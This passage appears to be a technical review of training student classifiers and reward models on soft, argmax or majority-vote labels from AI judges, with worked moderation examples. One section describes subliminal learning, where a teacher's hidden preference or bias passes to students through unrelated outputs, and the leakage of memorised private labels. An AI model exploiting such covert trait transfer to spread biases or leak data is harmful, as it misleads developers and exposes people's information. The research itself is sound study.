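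Research on teacher models gives a reason to choose a judge for the quality of its probabilities as well as its accuracy. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of six depths on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and used each one to teach the same eight-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, repeats the point that the most accurate teacher need not be the best. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that students taught by teachers with better probabilities reached higher accuracy and fluctuated less near the end of training.

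### Argmax labels as an endless majority vote

Suppose the developers draw several verdicts from the judge and record the majority. With one draw, this is a sampled label, and the borderline comment comes out "acceptable" 70% of the time. That rises to 78% with three draws and 90% with nine. As the number of draws grows, it approaches 100%, so the argmax label can be thought of as the majority of a very large number of verdicts. More draws make the label less noisy but move its average further from 0.70.

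Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out what a student learns from such votes. In their model, $m$ people label each item independently and a logistic regression learns from the results. If it trains on every individual label, it recovers the true probabilities. If it trains on majority votes, it still learns the boundary between the two classes, but its logits are too large by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. Its probabilities then describe how often a majority would choose a verdict, not how often one person would. For the borderline comment, taking the majority of nine votes raises the logit gap from 0.85 to about 2.2.

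Majority votes also lose some information about the boundary itself. With $m$ labellers per example, the variance of the estimated boundary falls in proportion to $1/m$ with individual labels but only $1/\sqrt{m}$ with majority votes. This assumes that the student's formula for turning features into probabilities matches how people label. If it doesn't, or if labellers follow different formulas, adding labellers stops improving the estimate from individual labels, while the estimate from majority votes keeps improving at the slower rate.

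The case for argmax labels is probably strongest when the student only has to pick the likelier verdict and the judge's probabilities are as unreliable as some of those in the calibration tests. Discarding the probabilities may then do little harm and could even help. Cheng and colleagues still got better results from keeping all the labels, in experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one. Students trained on majority votes were poorly calibrated and made more classification errors.

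A student that cannot tell similar comments apart will partly undo the rounding in argmax labels. If the judge's probability for "acceptable" ranges from 0.40 to 0.90 across a group of these comments, some get the argmax label "harmful", and the student learns what share of the group got each label. Argmax labels lose the most information about the less likely verdict when the judge favours the same verdict for every comment, as in the collection of 1,000 comments that all have a probability of 0.70 for "acceptable".

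### Reward models and the size of the gap

Judges that compare two chatbot answers often supply labels for a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r_A - r_B$$

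If the judge gives A a probability $p$ of being better, the cross-entropy loss and its derivative are

$$L(\Delta) = \ln(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + (1-p)\Delta, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - p$$

The derivative is zero when the model's probability equals $p$, which happens at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a 70/30 verdict, the loss is lowest when the gap between the student's two logits is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. An argmax label sets $p$, the probability of the more likely verdict, to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is then negative at every finite gap, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens.

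| Reward gap | Probability that A is better | Loss, soft label | Loss, argmax label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.51 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 3.00 | 0.00005 |

In practice the gap stops growing because the developers end training, penalise large weights, or include similar pairs with the opposite label. Its final size depends on these details and hardly at all on how contested the pair was. The chatbot earns reward in proportion to the gap, so a gap of 5 gives it as strong an incentive on a contested pair as on an obvious one.

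Lee and colleagues' work on RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is an early example of training reward models on soft AI labels. By the formula above, a label of [0.6, 0.4] corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. Human raters liked the resulting models about as much as ones trained on human preferences. That comparison was between AI and human labels, so it doesn't measure how much the soft labels contributed.

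The formula also helps explain why clamping helped in *Constitutional AI*. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and clamping it to 0.60 reduces the gap to 0.41. With clamping, the responses became less extreme, as one would expect if training had been pushing the chatbot toward very large gaps.

A reward model can't always match a set of soft labels, because it assigns each answer one number and the gaps between those numbers must add up. If it learns a 70% preference for A over B and for B over C, the gap between A and C must be 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 84%. A judge that compares A and C directly may well give a different probability, and then no set of rewards can match all three soft labels.

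### The founding experiments

The case for training on less likely answers comes mostly from image recognition. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network with two layers of 1,200 units on handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels.

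The teacher was nearly always certain, so the useful differences were between tiny probabilities. It might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and reverse the order for another image. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to 20 to make these differences large enough to affect training. They trained the student at the same temperature and set it back to 1 afterwards. A student that matches its teacher at temperature 20 also matches it at temperature 1, so this method doesn't flatten the student's final predictions, as training it to output 60/40 instead of 70/30 would.

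The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these 133 errors occurred because the constant that the network adds to its logit for "3" was too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose that correction using the test set, so the figure is somewhat optimistic, but the student had clearly learned to recognize 3s without training on any images of them.

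A set of comments for which the judge never ranks "harmful" first is a similar case. Argmax labels would never include that verdict, but soft labels would still teach the student which comments come closest to it. But the low constant suggests that if developers drop all the clearly harmful comments before training, the student may rank comments correctly and still underestimate how common harm is. A small labelled sample would be enough to correct that.

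Soft labels also reduced the amount of data needed. A speech model trained on all the data identified 58.9% of short sound frames correctly. A model trained on 3% of the data identified 44.5% correctly when it learned from hard labels and 57.0% when it learned from the first model's soft labels.

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) asked which part of the soft label was responsible. They gave students the same architecture as their teachers, to rule out compression as the explanation, and trained three groups of them on CIFAR-100. The first group learned from the teacher's soft labels. The second learned from soft labels with all the probabilities except the largest shuffled. The third learned from the correct hard labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's highest probability. Each row of the table gives the test errors, in percent, for one network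 size.

| Network | Teacher | Soft labels | Shuffled | Confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, soft labels lowered the error by about 1.0 percentage point, shuffled labels by 0.4 and confidence weighting by 0.1. Shuffled labels therefore kept roughly 40% of the benefit, even though they no longer showed which classes resemble each other. These differences are small. Retraining the smallest network on soft labels from a different random start gave an error of 17.61 instead of 16.95, so the pattern across all four networks is more convincing than any single row.

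The weak result for confidence weighting makes sense when there are only two verdicts. If a developer keeps the argmax label for the borderline comment but gives it a weight of 0.70, the gradient becomes $0.70(q - 1)$, which is smaller but still reaches zero only when the student is certain ($q = 1$). *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) ran similar tests on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and concluded that the teacher's confidence contributes nothing to distillation. Those tests also used confidence as a weight on hard labels, so they have little bearing on using confidence as a target.

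Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed that an accurate and well-calibrated teacher can still teach a student poorly. Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With two verdicts and a smoothing level of 0.1, a hard label of 1 and 0 becomes 0.95 and 0.05. On handwritten digits, smoothing the teacher's training labels lowered the teacher's error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised its student's error from 0.74% to 0.91%.

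Müller and colleagues' explanation is that smoothing makes the teacher treat all images of one class alike, which erases differences a student could learn from. Yet smoothing improved average calibration, cutting the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0 to 2.4 percentage points. A judge's probabilities could likewise be right on average even if it gave obvious and contested comments nearly the same label.

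Later work disagreed about how general this is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argued that the benefits of a smoothed teacher usually outweigh the loss. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) traced part of the conflict to temperature, because distilling from a smoothed teacher at higher temperatures makes the student distinguish less clearly between similar classes.

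### One free number per comment

A soft label over $K$ classes has $K - 1$ free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one. That makes nine for digits, 99 for CIFAR-100 and one for the borderline comment, which has two possible verdicts. The comment's label of 0.70/0.30 can't show which classes resemble each other, because "harmful" is the only alternative. Shuffling the smaller probabilities, as Furlanello and colleagues did, would have no effect because there is only one smaller probability.

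Their shuffled students are therefore the closest match in the early work to students of a two-verdict judge. The comparison is rough because shuffling also taught those students false resemblances, so students of a two-verdict judge may keep more than 40% of the benefit. Still, it suggests that one shouldn't expect the full gains of the image experiments.

The single probability in a soft label still varies from one comment to the next, so a student can learn that a sarcastic tone lowers it a little and a veiled threat lowers it a lot. With argmax labels, the student can learn this only from comments where the tone or threat changes which verdict is most likely.

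Menon and colleagues tested the two-class case on artificial data with ten features and known class probabilities. The best possible classifier would have been right about 79% of the time. They trained a logistic regression on either single labels or the true probabilities, repeated this 100 times for each of several training-set sizes, and tested it on 10,000 new items. Training on the true probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy when there were few training items, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. The variance benefit therefore doesn't require many classes. It matters most when labelled items are scarce, which happens less often with AI judges than with human annotators.

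Kohli's experiments used human votes on sentence pairs with three possible labels, which is close to the two-verdict case. Kohli also tested label smoothing, a possible substitute for soft labels that needs no extra annotation. At five levels of smoothing, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.446 and 0.489, about the same as with plain majority labels and far below the 0.643 for soft labels.

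Smoothing failed because it adds the same uncertainty to every item. At its heaviest setting, it beat soft labels on the third of the items where people disagreed most, with an average divergence from the human votes of 0.143 against 0.167. On the clearest third it was much worse, at 0.265 against 0.121. Accuracy hardly differed between any of the methods. It was 77.8% for soft labels and 76.9% for majority labels, a gap that could be chance. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily conclude that soft labels made no difference.

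### Newer evidence from language models and people

Those soft labels came from people. A judge's probabilities can be equally useful only if they contain information about human disagreement that the top verdict lacks. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this with three recent models on two datasets. One had 3,575 news sentences that five people had each classified as factual, opinion or mixed. The other had 2,235 online comments that at least two people had checked for hate speech. The models wrote out their probabilities as text, without reasoning first. Wang and Li turned each answer into a soft label and an argmax label and compared both with the human votes. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

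| Texts | Judge | Soft label | Argmax label |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 |
| News sentences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| News sentences | Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 |
| Online comments | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Online comments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Online comments | Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 0.332 |

Soft labels were closer to the votes in all six cases. They roughly halved the divergence for news sentences but reduced it by only 9% to 23% for online comments. Part of the reduction is automatic, since an argmax label always scores badly when votes are split, and even uniform smoothing might have reduced the divergence.

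In a second, more telling test, Wang and Li checked whether a higher stated probability went with more human agreement among news sentences with the same top verdict. It did for sentences that the models labelled factual or opinion, but not for those labelled mixed. The probabilities therefore contain information about which sentences are contested, at least for two of the three verdicts.

Wang and Li then used the labels to estimate quantities such as how the share of opinion sentences differs between partisan and centrist outlets. When they used the labels directly, soft labels gave the smaller error in only five of nine comparisons. When they corrected the estimates with a small sample of human labels, soft labels gave the smaller error in all nine, by 3% to 21% under one correction method and 1% to 4% under the other. Soft labels seem to carry extra information, but their probabilities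 are too poorly calibrated to use without correction. The study didn't train a student on either kind of label, so it doesn't show how much of that information a student would learn.

In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) trained two student classifiers on an existing set of search results for controversial questions. Three people had already labelled each document as for the claim, against it, neutral or unrelated, and the team had three small language models label the documents again. They trained the classifiers on majority votes or soft labels from either the people or the models, then measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall and here weights all four verdicts equally.

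With human labels, training on soft labels raised F1 from 33.8 to 46.8 for the weaker classifier and from 57.2 to 61.9 for the stronger one. But with the language models' labels, F1 was about 19 for both classifiers, whether the labels were hard or soft. In *Don't waste a single annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), soft labels built from annotators' confidence and disagreement also improved accuracy and calibration, even on a test set of hard labels.

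Recall was 25% and precision was a quarter of accuracy, exactly what a classifier scores if it gives every document the same one of the four verdicts. (One of the four runs differed very slightly.) The three labelling models had agreed unanimously on just 11% of documents, and there were only 505 training examples. Soft labels lowered the classifiers' average confidence from about 60% to 30%, close to the 25% of a uniform guess, but the classifiers were just as unhelpful. The labelling models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this result is better read as a warning about weak judges than as a general finding about soft labels.

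### Memorised facts and unintended traits

Soft labels can also teach a student things the developers never intended. Suppose a judge computes its logit gap as a weighted sum of $d$ features. A soft label $p$ gives the exact value of that sum, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, while an argmax label gives only its sign. With soft labels for $d$ suitably varied comments, the student has $d$ equations and can solve for every weight. It then reproduces the judge completely, including the judge's mistakes and anything the judge has memorised.

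Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, demonstrated this with a two-class logistic regression. They paired random inputs with random labels, so a teacher could get the labels right only by memorising them. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the items. Given enough soft labels, the student got at least 99% of the remaining items right. With hard labels it could only have guessed, because the correct labels of those items are unrelated to the correct labels of the items it trained on.

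Leakage also occurred when the student couldn't recover the teacher exactly. In a test with a small neural network and three random classes, students trained on hard labels got about 30% of the unseen items right, and students trained on soft labels got about 50%. The effect also appeared in small transformers, including a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on random sequences.

Temperature made a large difference. In one experiment, the teachers had memorised sums in modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) but had not yet learned the rule. At temperature 10, students could recover sums that only the teacher had seen, but like the teachers, they didn't learn the rule. At temperature 0.1, where the soft labels were almost hard, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher, and with enough examples they learned the rule. Soft labels make a student follow its judge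 more closely, which helps only to the extent that the judge is right.

For a moderation judge, the memorised items could be human rulings on particular comments, some of them private. Soft labels on other comments could in principle carry traces of those rulings. Recovering them from a judge with billions of parameters would take far more labels than it did with these small models, and none of these experiments tried it with ordinary verdicts, so the practical risk is hard to estimate.

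Students can also pick up a teacher's preferences through subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to that trait. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues removed every explicit mention of a teacher's favourite animal from its text, and students trained on that text still acquired the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared two routes. In the first, students trained on number sequences sampled from the teacher, so every token was a sampled label. In the second, students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's full distribution over the next token.

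The preference passed to the student by both routes. Soft labels transferred it more consistently and with less training, and a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. The two routes also differed in who wrote the text, so the label format may not explain the whole difference.

Sampled labels are therefore no safeguard. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. After this change, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the smaller models and 5% to 36% in a set of larger ones. By analogy, a judge's bias could survive in how often it gives each verdict, whichever rule turns its probabilities into labels.

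The effect was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model. With sampled numbers, 97% of these students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and their probability for the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. In a relabelling round, the student often starts from the same pretrained model as the judge, which is the riskier case.

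Soft labels for verdicts cover far fewer options than the ones in this study, which covered about 50,000 tokens at every position. When Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed the animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear. Keeping only the two verdict probabilities should reduce it further, and starting the student from a different pretrained model should weaken what is left. Neither precaution will stop a student from learning a bias that affects the verdicts themselves.

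## Argmax labels across rounds

With argmax labels, the borderline comment's probability of "harmful" drops from 0.30 to zero in one round if the student fits its training data perfectly. When that student becomes the judge, its argmax label for the comment is the same, so the probability stays at zero in every later round.

In practice, student models do not become completely certain. A student that finished training with a probability of 0.95 on the other label would still give "harmful" 0.05, but the next argmax label would discard that too. The label could change back to "harmful" only if the probability of "harmful" rose above one half. Argmax labels on this comment always lower that probability, so the increase would have to come from similar comments labelled "harmful".

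### What survives in a mixed collection

The argmax rule produces no "harmful" labels for the collection of 1,000 comments at 70/30, but most collections are more varied. The table shows how many "harmful" labels sampling would produce on average, and how many the argmax rule produces, for an invented collection that is more varied.

| Judge's probability of "harmful" | Comments | "Harmful" labels, sampled | "Harmful" labels, argmax |
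|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 480 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 160 | 72 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 234 | 60 |

Argmax assigns "harmful" only to the 60 comments where the judge ranks it first. Its share of the labels falls from 23.4% to 6%, because most of its probability was spread over comments that the judge considered more likely to be acceptable. Argmax can also overstate "harmful". It does so slightly on the 60 comments, where the judge gave "harmful" a probability of 0.80. If the judge gave it 0.60 on every comment, all 1,000 would get that label.

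Argmax totals are also sensitive to small changes in probability near one half. Suppose a new prompt moves the 160 comments at 0.45 to 0.55. The expected share of "harmful" verdicts rises from 23.4% to 25%, but the share of "harmful" argmax labels jumps from 6% to 22%. The next student is then trained on a very different dataset, although the judge's probabilities have hardly changed.

### Majority voting as a gradual argmax

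Some developers sample several verdicts per comment and record the majority. This erases minority verdicts too, but over several rounds. Let $p$ be the judge's probability for "harmful". With five independent verdicts, "harmful" wins if it comes up three, four or five times, which by the binomial formula has probability

$$f(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five verdicts are "harmful", and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. At $p = 0.30$ the three terms are about 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, and their sum before rounding is about 0.163.

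Suppose the student learns how often each majority label occurs on comments like this one, as in the analysis by Cheng and colleagues. Its probability for "harmful" is then 0.163. In the next round the student becomes the judge, and the probability that its majority label is "harmful" is $f(0.163) = 0.033$. The table continues the calculation for different numbers of votes.

| Votes per comment | Starting probability | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
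|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a sampled label) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.163 | 0.033 | 0.0004 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.0008 | about 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.407 | 0.329 | 0.204 |

The single-vote row gives the average, since chance can move the share in either direction. In the other rows the decline speeds up as the probability shrinks, because $f(p)$ is close to $10p^3$ when $p$ is small. The probability of a verdict that starts at 0.45 falls more slowly at first, but with five votes it reaches 0.002 after five rounds. Only a verdict at exactly 0.50 would keep the same probability. Any small gap from 0.50 grows by a factor of about 1.9 per round.

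Adding votes makes each label more repeatable and removes the minority verdict faster. With infinitely many votes, majority voting becomes the argmax rule, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves for two competing answers. For more than two verdicts, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) replaces the binomial formula with the multinomial one, and the winner no longer needs more than half the votes. If a judge gives "acceptable" 0.40, "harassment" 0.35 and "hate speech" 0.25, the argmax label is "acceptable", even though the judge gives a 60% probability to some kind of violation. Merging the two violations into one category before taking the argmax would change the label to a violation.

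### Classifiers that reproduce the share anyway

So far the student's top verdict has always been the more likely one. This can fail when a classifier fits its training labels exactly. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image network to sort small photographs into animals and objects, after changing the labels of 30% of the cats to "object". They trained it until it made no errors on these labels. On new photographs, the network's top choice was "object" for about 30% of the cats but rarely for other animals, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats. An ideal classifier would have chosen "animal" for every cat, since 70% of the cats in the training set had that label.

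The simplest classifier with this property gives a new comment the label of the most similar comment in its training set. If 30% of the sarcastic comments in the training set are labelled "harmful", about 30% of new sarcastic comments will get that label too. If the classifier takes a majority vote among the five most similar comments, and their labels are independent, the share drops to 16.3%, by the same formula as before.

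Nakkiran and Bansal call the general effect distributional generalisation: a classifier's outputs on new items have the same distribution as its outputs on the training items. For label proportions within groups, they state two conditions:

- The classifier fits its training labels exactly. When they stopped training early, the network had not yet learned the false labels on the training cats, so it did not reproduce them on new ones.
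- The same kind of model could learn to recognise the group. More precisely, if it trained on the same number of examples labelled by group, it would identify the group of a new example with high accuracy. A simpler network that could not distinguish cats from dogs did not show the effect for cats.

The claim remains a conjecture for most models. Nakkiran and Bansal proved it only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, under a mild assumption about how evenly test items match up with training items. Their experiments support it for neural networks, kernel methods and decision trees. The claim fails for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, because a vote among models approaches the argmax.

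In a relabelling loop, this effect could preserve a minority verdict's share within a group if the training labels already contain that verdict, for example because people or a sampling rule produced the first set. A student that fits those labels exactly would mark about 30% of new sarcastic comments as harmful, and a student trained on its labels could do the same. The effect can't preserve the minority share for the 1,000 comments at 70/30, because their argmax labels contain no "harmful" verdicts to reproduce.

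Even where the effect holds, a correct share is weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct. In one experiment with ten classes of unequal size, classifiers with test errors between 9% and 41% all assigned roughly the right proportion of images to each class. Developers may also remove the effect by accident when they use early stopping, penalties on large weights or ensembles. These methods can all improve accuracy on noisy labels, partly by moving predictions towards the more likely label.

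### Fallback labels and rare verdicts

Argmax labels can also favour a fallback verdict such as "Other" or "Neutral". If a judge gives "Other" 0.40 and spreads the remaining 0.60 over seven topics, "Other" becomes the label. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social-media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. "Other" made up 51.8% of the topic labels and "Neutral" 65.3% of the sentiment labels. The chatbots marked fewer than 5% of comments as hateful and fewer than 4% as sarcastic.

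Most comments may really be neutral, so those totals do not prove that the chatbots overused the fallbacks. Comparing the chatbots' labels with human labels on the same 500 comments is more informative.

| Label | People | Average of the four chatbots | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 58% | 71% | 34% |
| Neutral | 63% | 77% | 35% |
| Hateful | 9.2% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Sarcastic | 7.0% | 2.7% | 6.6% |

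The instructions probably explain part of the gap. They told annotators to default to "Other", "Neutral" and "No" for unclear comments, and the chatbots' prompt also asked for neutral labels where appropriate. However, the human annotators worked from the same guidelines and used the two fallbacks less than three of the chatbots did, though more than the fourth, Claude. The chatbots returned one label per question, without probabilities, so the data cannot show how often "hateful" was almost as likely as the label returned.

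Students trained on the chatbots' labels did worse on the rare verdicts. Pramanik and colleagues tested three students per question against the human labels, using macro-F1, which weights all verdicts equally. The students scored 0.48 or 0.49 for hatefulness and 0.48 for sarcasm. A classifier that answered "No" to every comment would score 0.48 on both, so the students seem to have found almost none of the hateful or sarcastic comments, though their accuracy was still around 90%. The share of comments labelled "hateful" therefore seems to have fallen from 9.2% to 2.8% when the chatbots did the labelling, and then to almost zero when the students did.

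The same pattern appears in English. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained small classifiers on either human labels or labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Texts | Macro-F1, human labels | Macro-F1, Qwen labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, Qwen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (balanced) | 93.8 | 92.9 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
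| Political manifestos (imbalanced) | 79.4 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 71.5 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets (highly imbalanced) | 75.2 | 56.5 | 91.1 | 83.9 |

Performance barely fell on the balanced reviews. On the other two sets, macro-F1 fell by nearly 19 points and accuracy by much less. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the Qwen model and its students did poorly on the minority classes. On the tweets, students of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a macro-F1 of 65.2, higher than students of the 7-billion-parameter model. Results from the larger model's labels varied by about five points between runs, so part of that difference may be chance.

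Both studies stop after one student. If each new student missed a tenth of the "harmful" labels it had learned from and added no others, the 60 argmax labels in the mixed collection would fall to about 21 after ten rounds. In practice, students also add false "harmful" labels, which could slow or reverse the decline.

### Models trained on their own majority answers

Most research on repeated training with majority answers uses math problems, where researchers can check results against known solutions. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Training then rewards the responses that reached that answer. Each update works like a small relabelling round because the updated model then produces new majority answers.

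*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a wrong answer wins a vote, training makes the model more likely to give that answer, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The winning answer was wrong more often on harder problems.

More votes do not help when the model favours a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong label: chance, when the sampled majority differs from the answer the model favours overall, and bias, when the model favours a wrong answer. For two possible answers, let $V$ be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the favoured answer. The probability of a wrong label is $V$ if the model favours the right answer and $1 - V$ if it favours the wrong one. Extra votes shrink $V$, so they make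 a wrong label less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a single sampled label is right 30% of the time, but a five-vote label is right only 16% of the time. Without outside information, there is no way to tell whether a confident majority is right.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems as three models trained on their own majority answers, with 64 votes per problem. Overall, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Results on the MATH-500 benchmark show how much this depends on the model.

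| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Average accuracy rose for all three models because they became more consistent on problems they could already solve. Among the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the majority vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the final third. When accuracy on a problem fell, it rarely recovered.

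Lin and colleagues also tested a way to protect minority answers. While the winning answer to a problem was still changing, they gave a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. This raised Llama's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.6%. With 64 votes on the borderline comment, "harmful" would get about 19 on average and would usually reach the 16 needed to qualify. The rule would not help a verdict with a probability of 0.10, which would average only about 6 votes.

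Other experiments had better results. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes training on 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was initially wrong on almost all of them. After 100 steps, the majority was right on none of them, yet the model had improved on two other sets of problems. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), training on majority answers worked about as well as training on the correct ones for the first 15 steps. Of 134 difficult problems, nearly all absent from the training data, the majority was initially wrong on 66. By step 20 it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as sampling noise would explain.

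*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar gain for a related method. On a set of competition problems, the winning answer's average share of the votes rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and the winning answer was right more often. The model also solved some problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. Concentrating probability on answers the model already gave cannot explain this, so it must have learned something from other problems.

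These gains probably depend on the problems having right answers and shared methods, so that practice on one algebra problem can correct a mistake on another. No shared method would lead readers who disagree about a sarcastic comment to one verdict, so better reasoning would not restore the 0.30. The rise in the winning answer's vote share is welcome in mathematics, but for a contested comment it means losing the minority verdict.

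How quickly that loss happens depends on the model that each update starts from. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that if the reference stays fixed, a majority reward lowers the probability of a correct minority answer once, and repeating the same update has no further effect. For the borderline comment, a reward that multiplied the odds of "acceptable" by 2.7 would lower the probability of "harmful" from 0.30 to 0.14 and leave it there. If the previous student served as the reference in each round, as in the method that Wang and colleagues propose, the same reward would lower it to 0.14, 0.06 and 0.02 over three rounds. Keeping the original judge as the reference is therefore a simple way to limit the loss, but it also limits what later rounds can learn.

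### When the minority labels are errors

Argmax labels make sense if the minority labels are mistakes. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that argmax labels can help over one round of retraining. A first classifier learns from noisy labels and then replaces every label in the training set with its own top prediction. A second classifier learns from the replacements.

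Random mistakes partly cancel out when a classifier learns from many similar items, so the first classifier is often right about an item whose given label was wrong. This works best for items far from the boundary between the classes. In one example with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When the classes were close together, retraining did not help.

The proof covers large datasets with many features and relies on these assumptions:

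- Every item has one true label out of two, and a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, with a gap on either side. In the directions along the boundary, the features follow a Gaussian distribution.
- Noise flips each given label independently, with the same probability $p$ for every item.
- $p$ is below one half but close to it. The theorem does not state how close, so it may not cover a noise rate of 0.30.
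- The number of training items lies between $k \log k$ and $dk$, ignoring constant factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $k = d/(1-2p)^2$.

The lower limit ensures that the first classifier has enough data to become more accurate than the labels it replaces. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may only reflect their method of proof. The classifiers are also very simple. Each one multiplies every training item's features by that item's label, +1 or −1, and uses the averages as its weights.

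Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. In the noisiest test on CIFAR-10, noise added to protect label privacy left only 32.6% of the training labels correct. The first network's predictions on the same images were 59.3% correct. Retraining on all of these predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on images where the prediction matched the given label raised it to 63.8%, even though that left just 31% of the data. The second method needs the original labels, so a loop that overwrites them each round can't use it.

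None of this applies to the borderline comment unless it has one true label. Argmax retraining would remove many of the mistakes if careless raters had marked 30% of harmless comments as harmful. But if 30% of readers really find the comment harmful, retraining removes their view, and accuracy against majority labels could rise even as this happens. The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for AI judges. Pramanik et al. and Lu and Smith both found errors concentrated on rare verdicts, and averaging over similar items does not cancel errors in the same direction.

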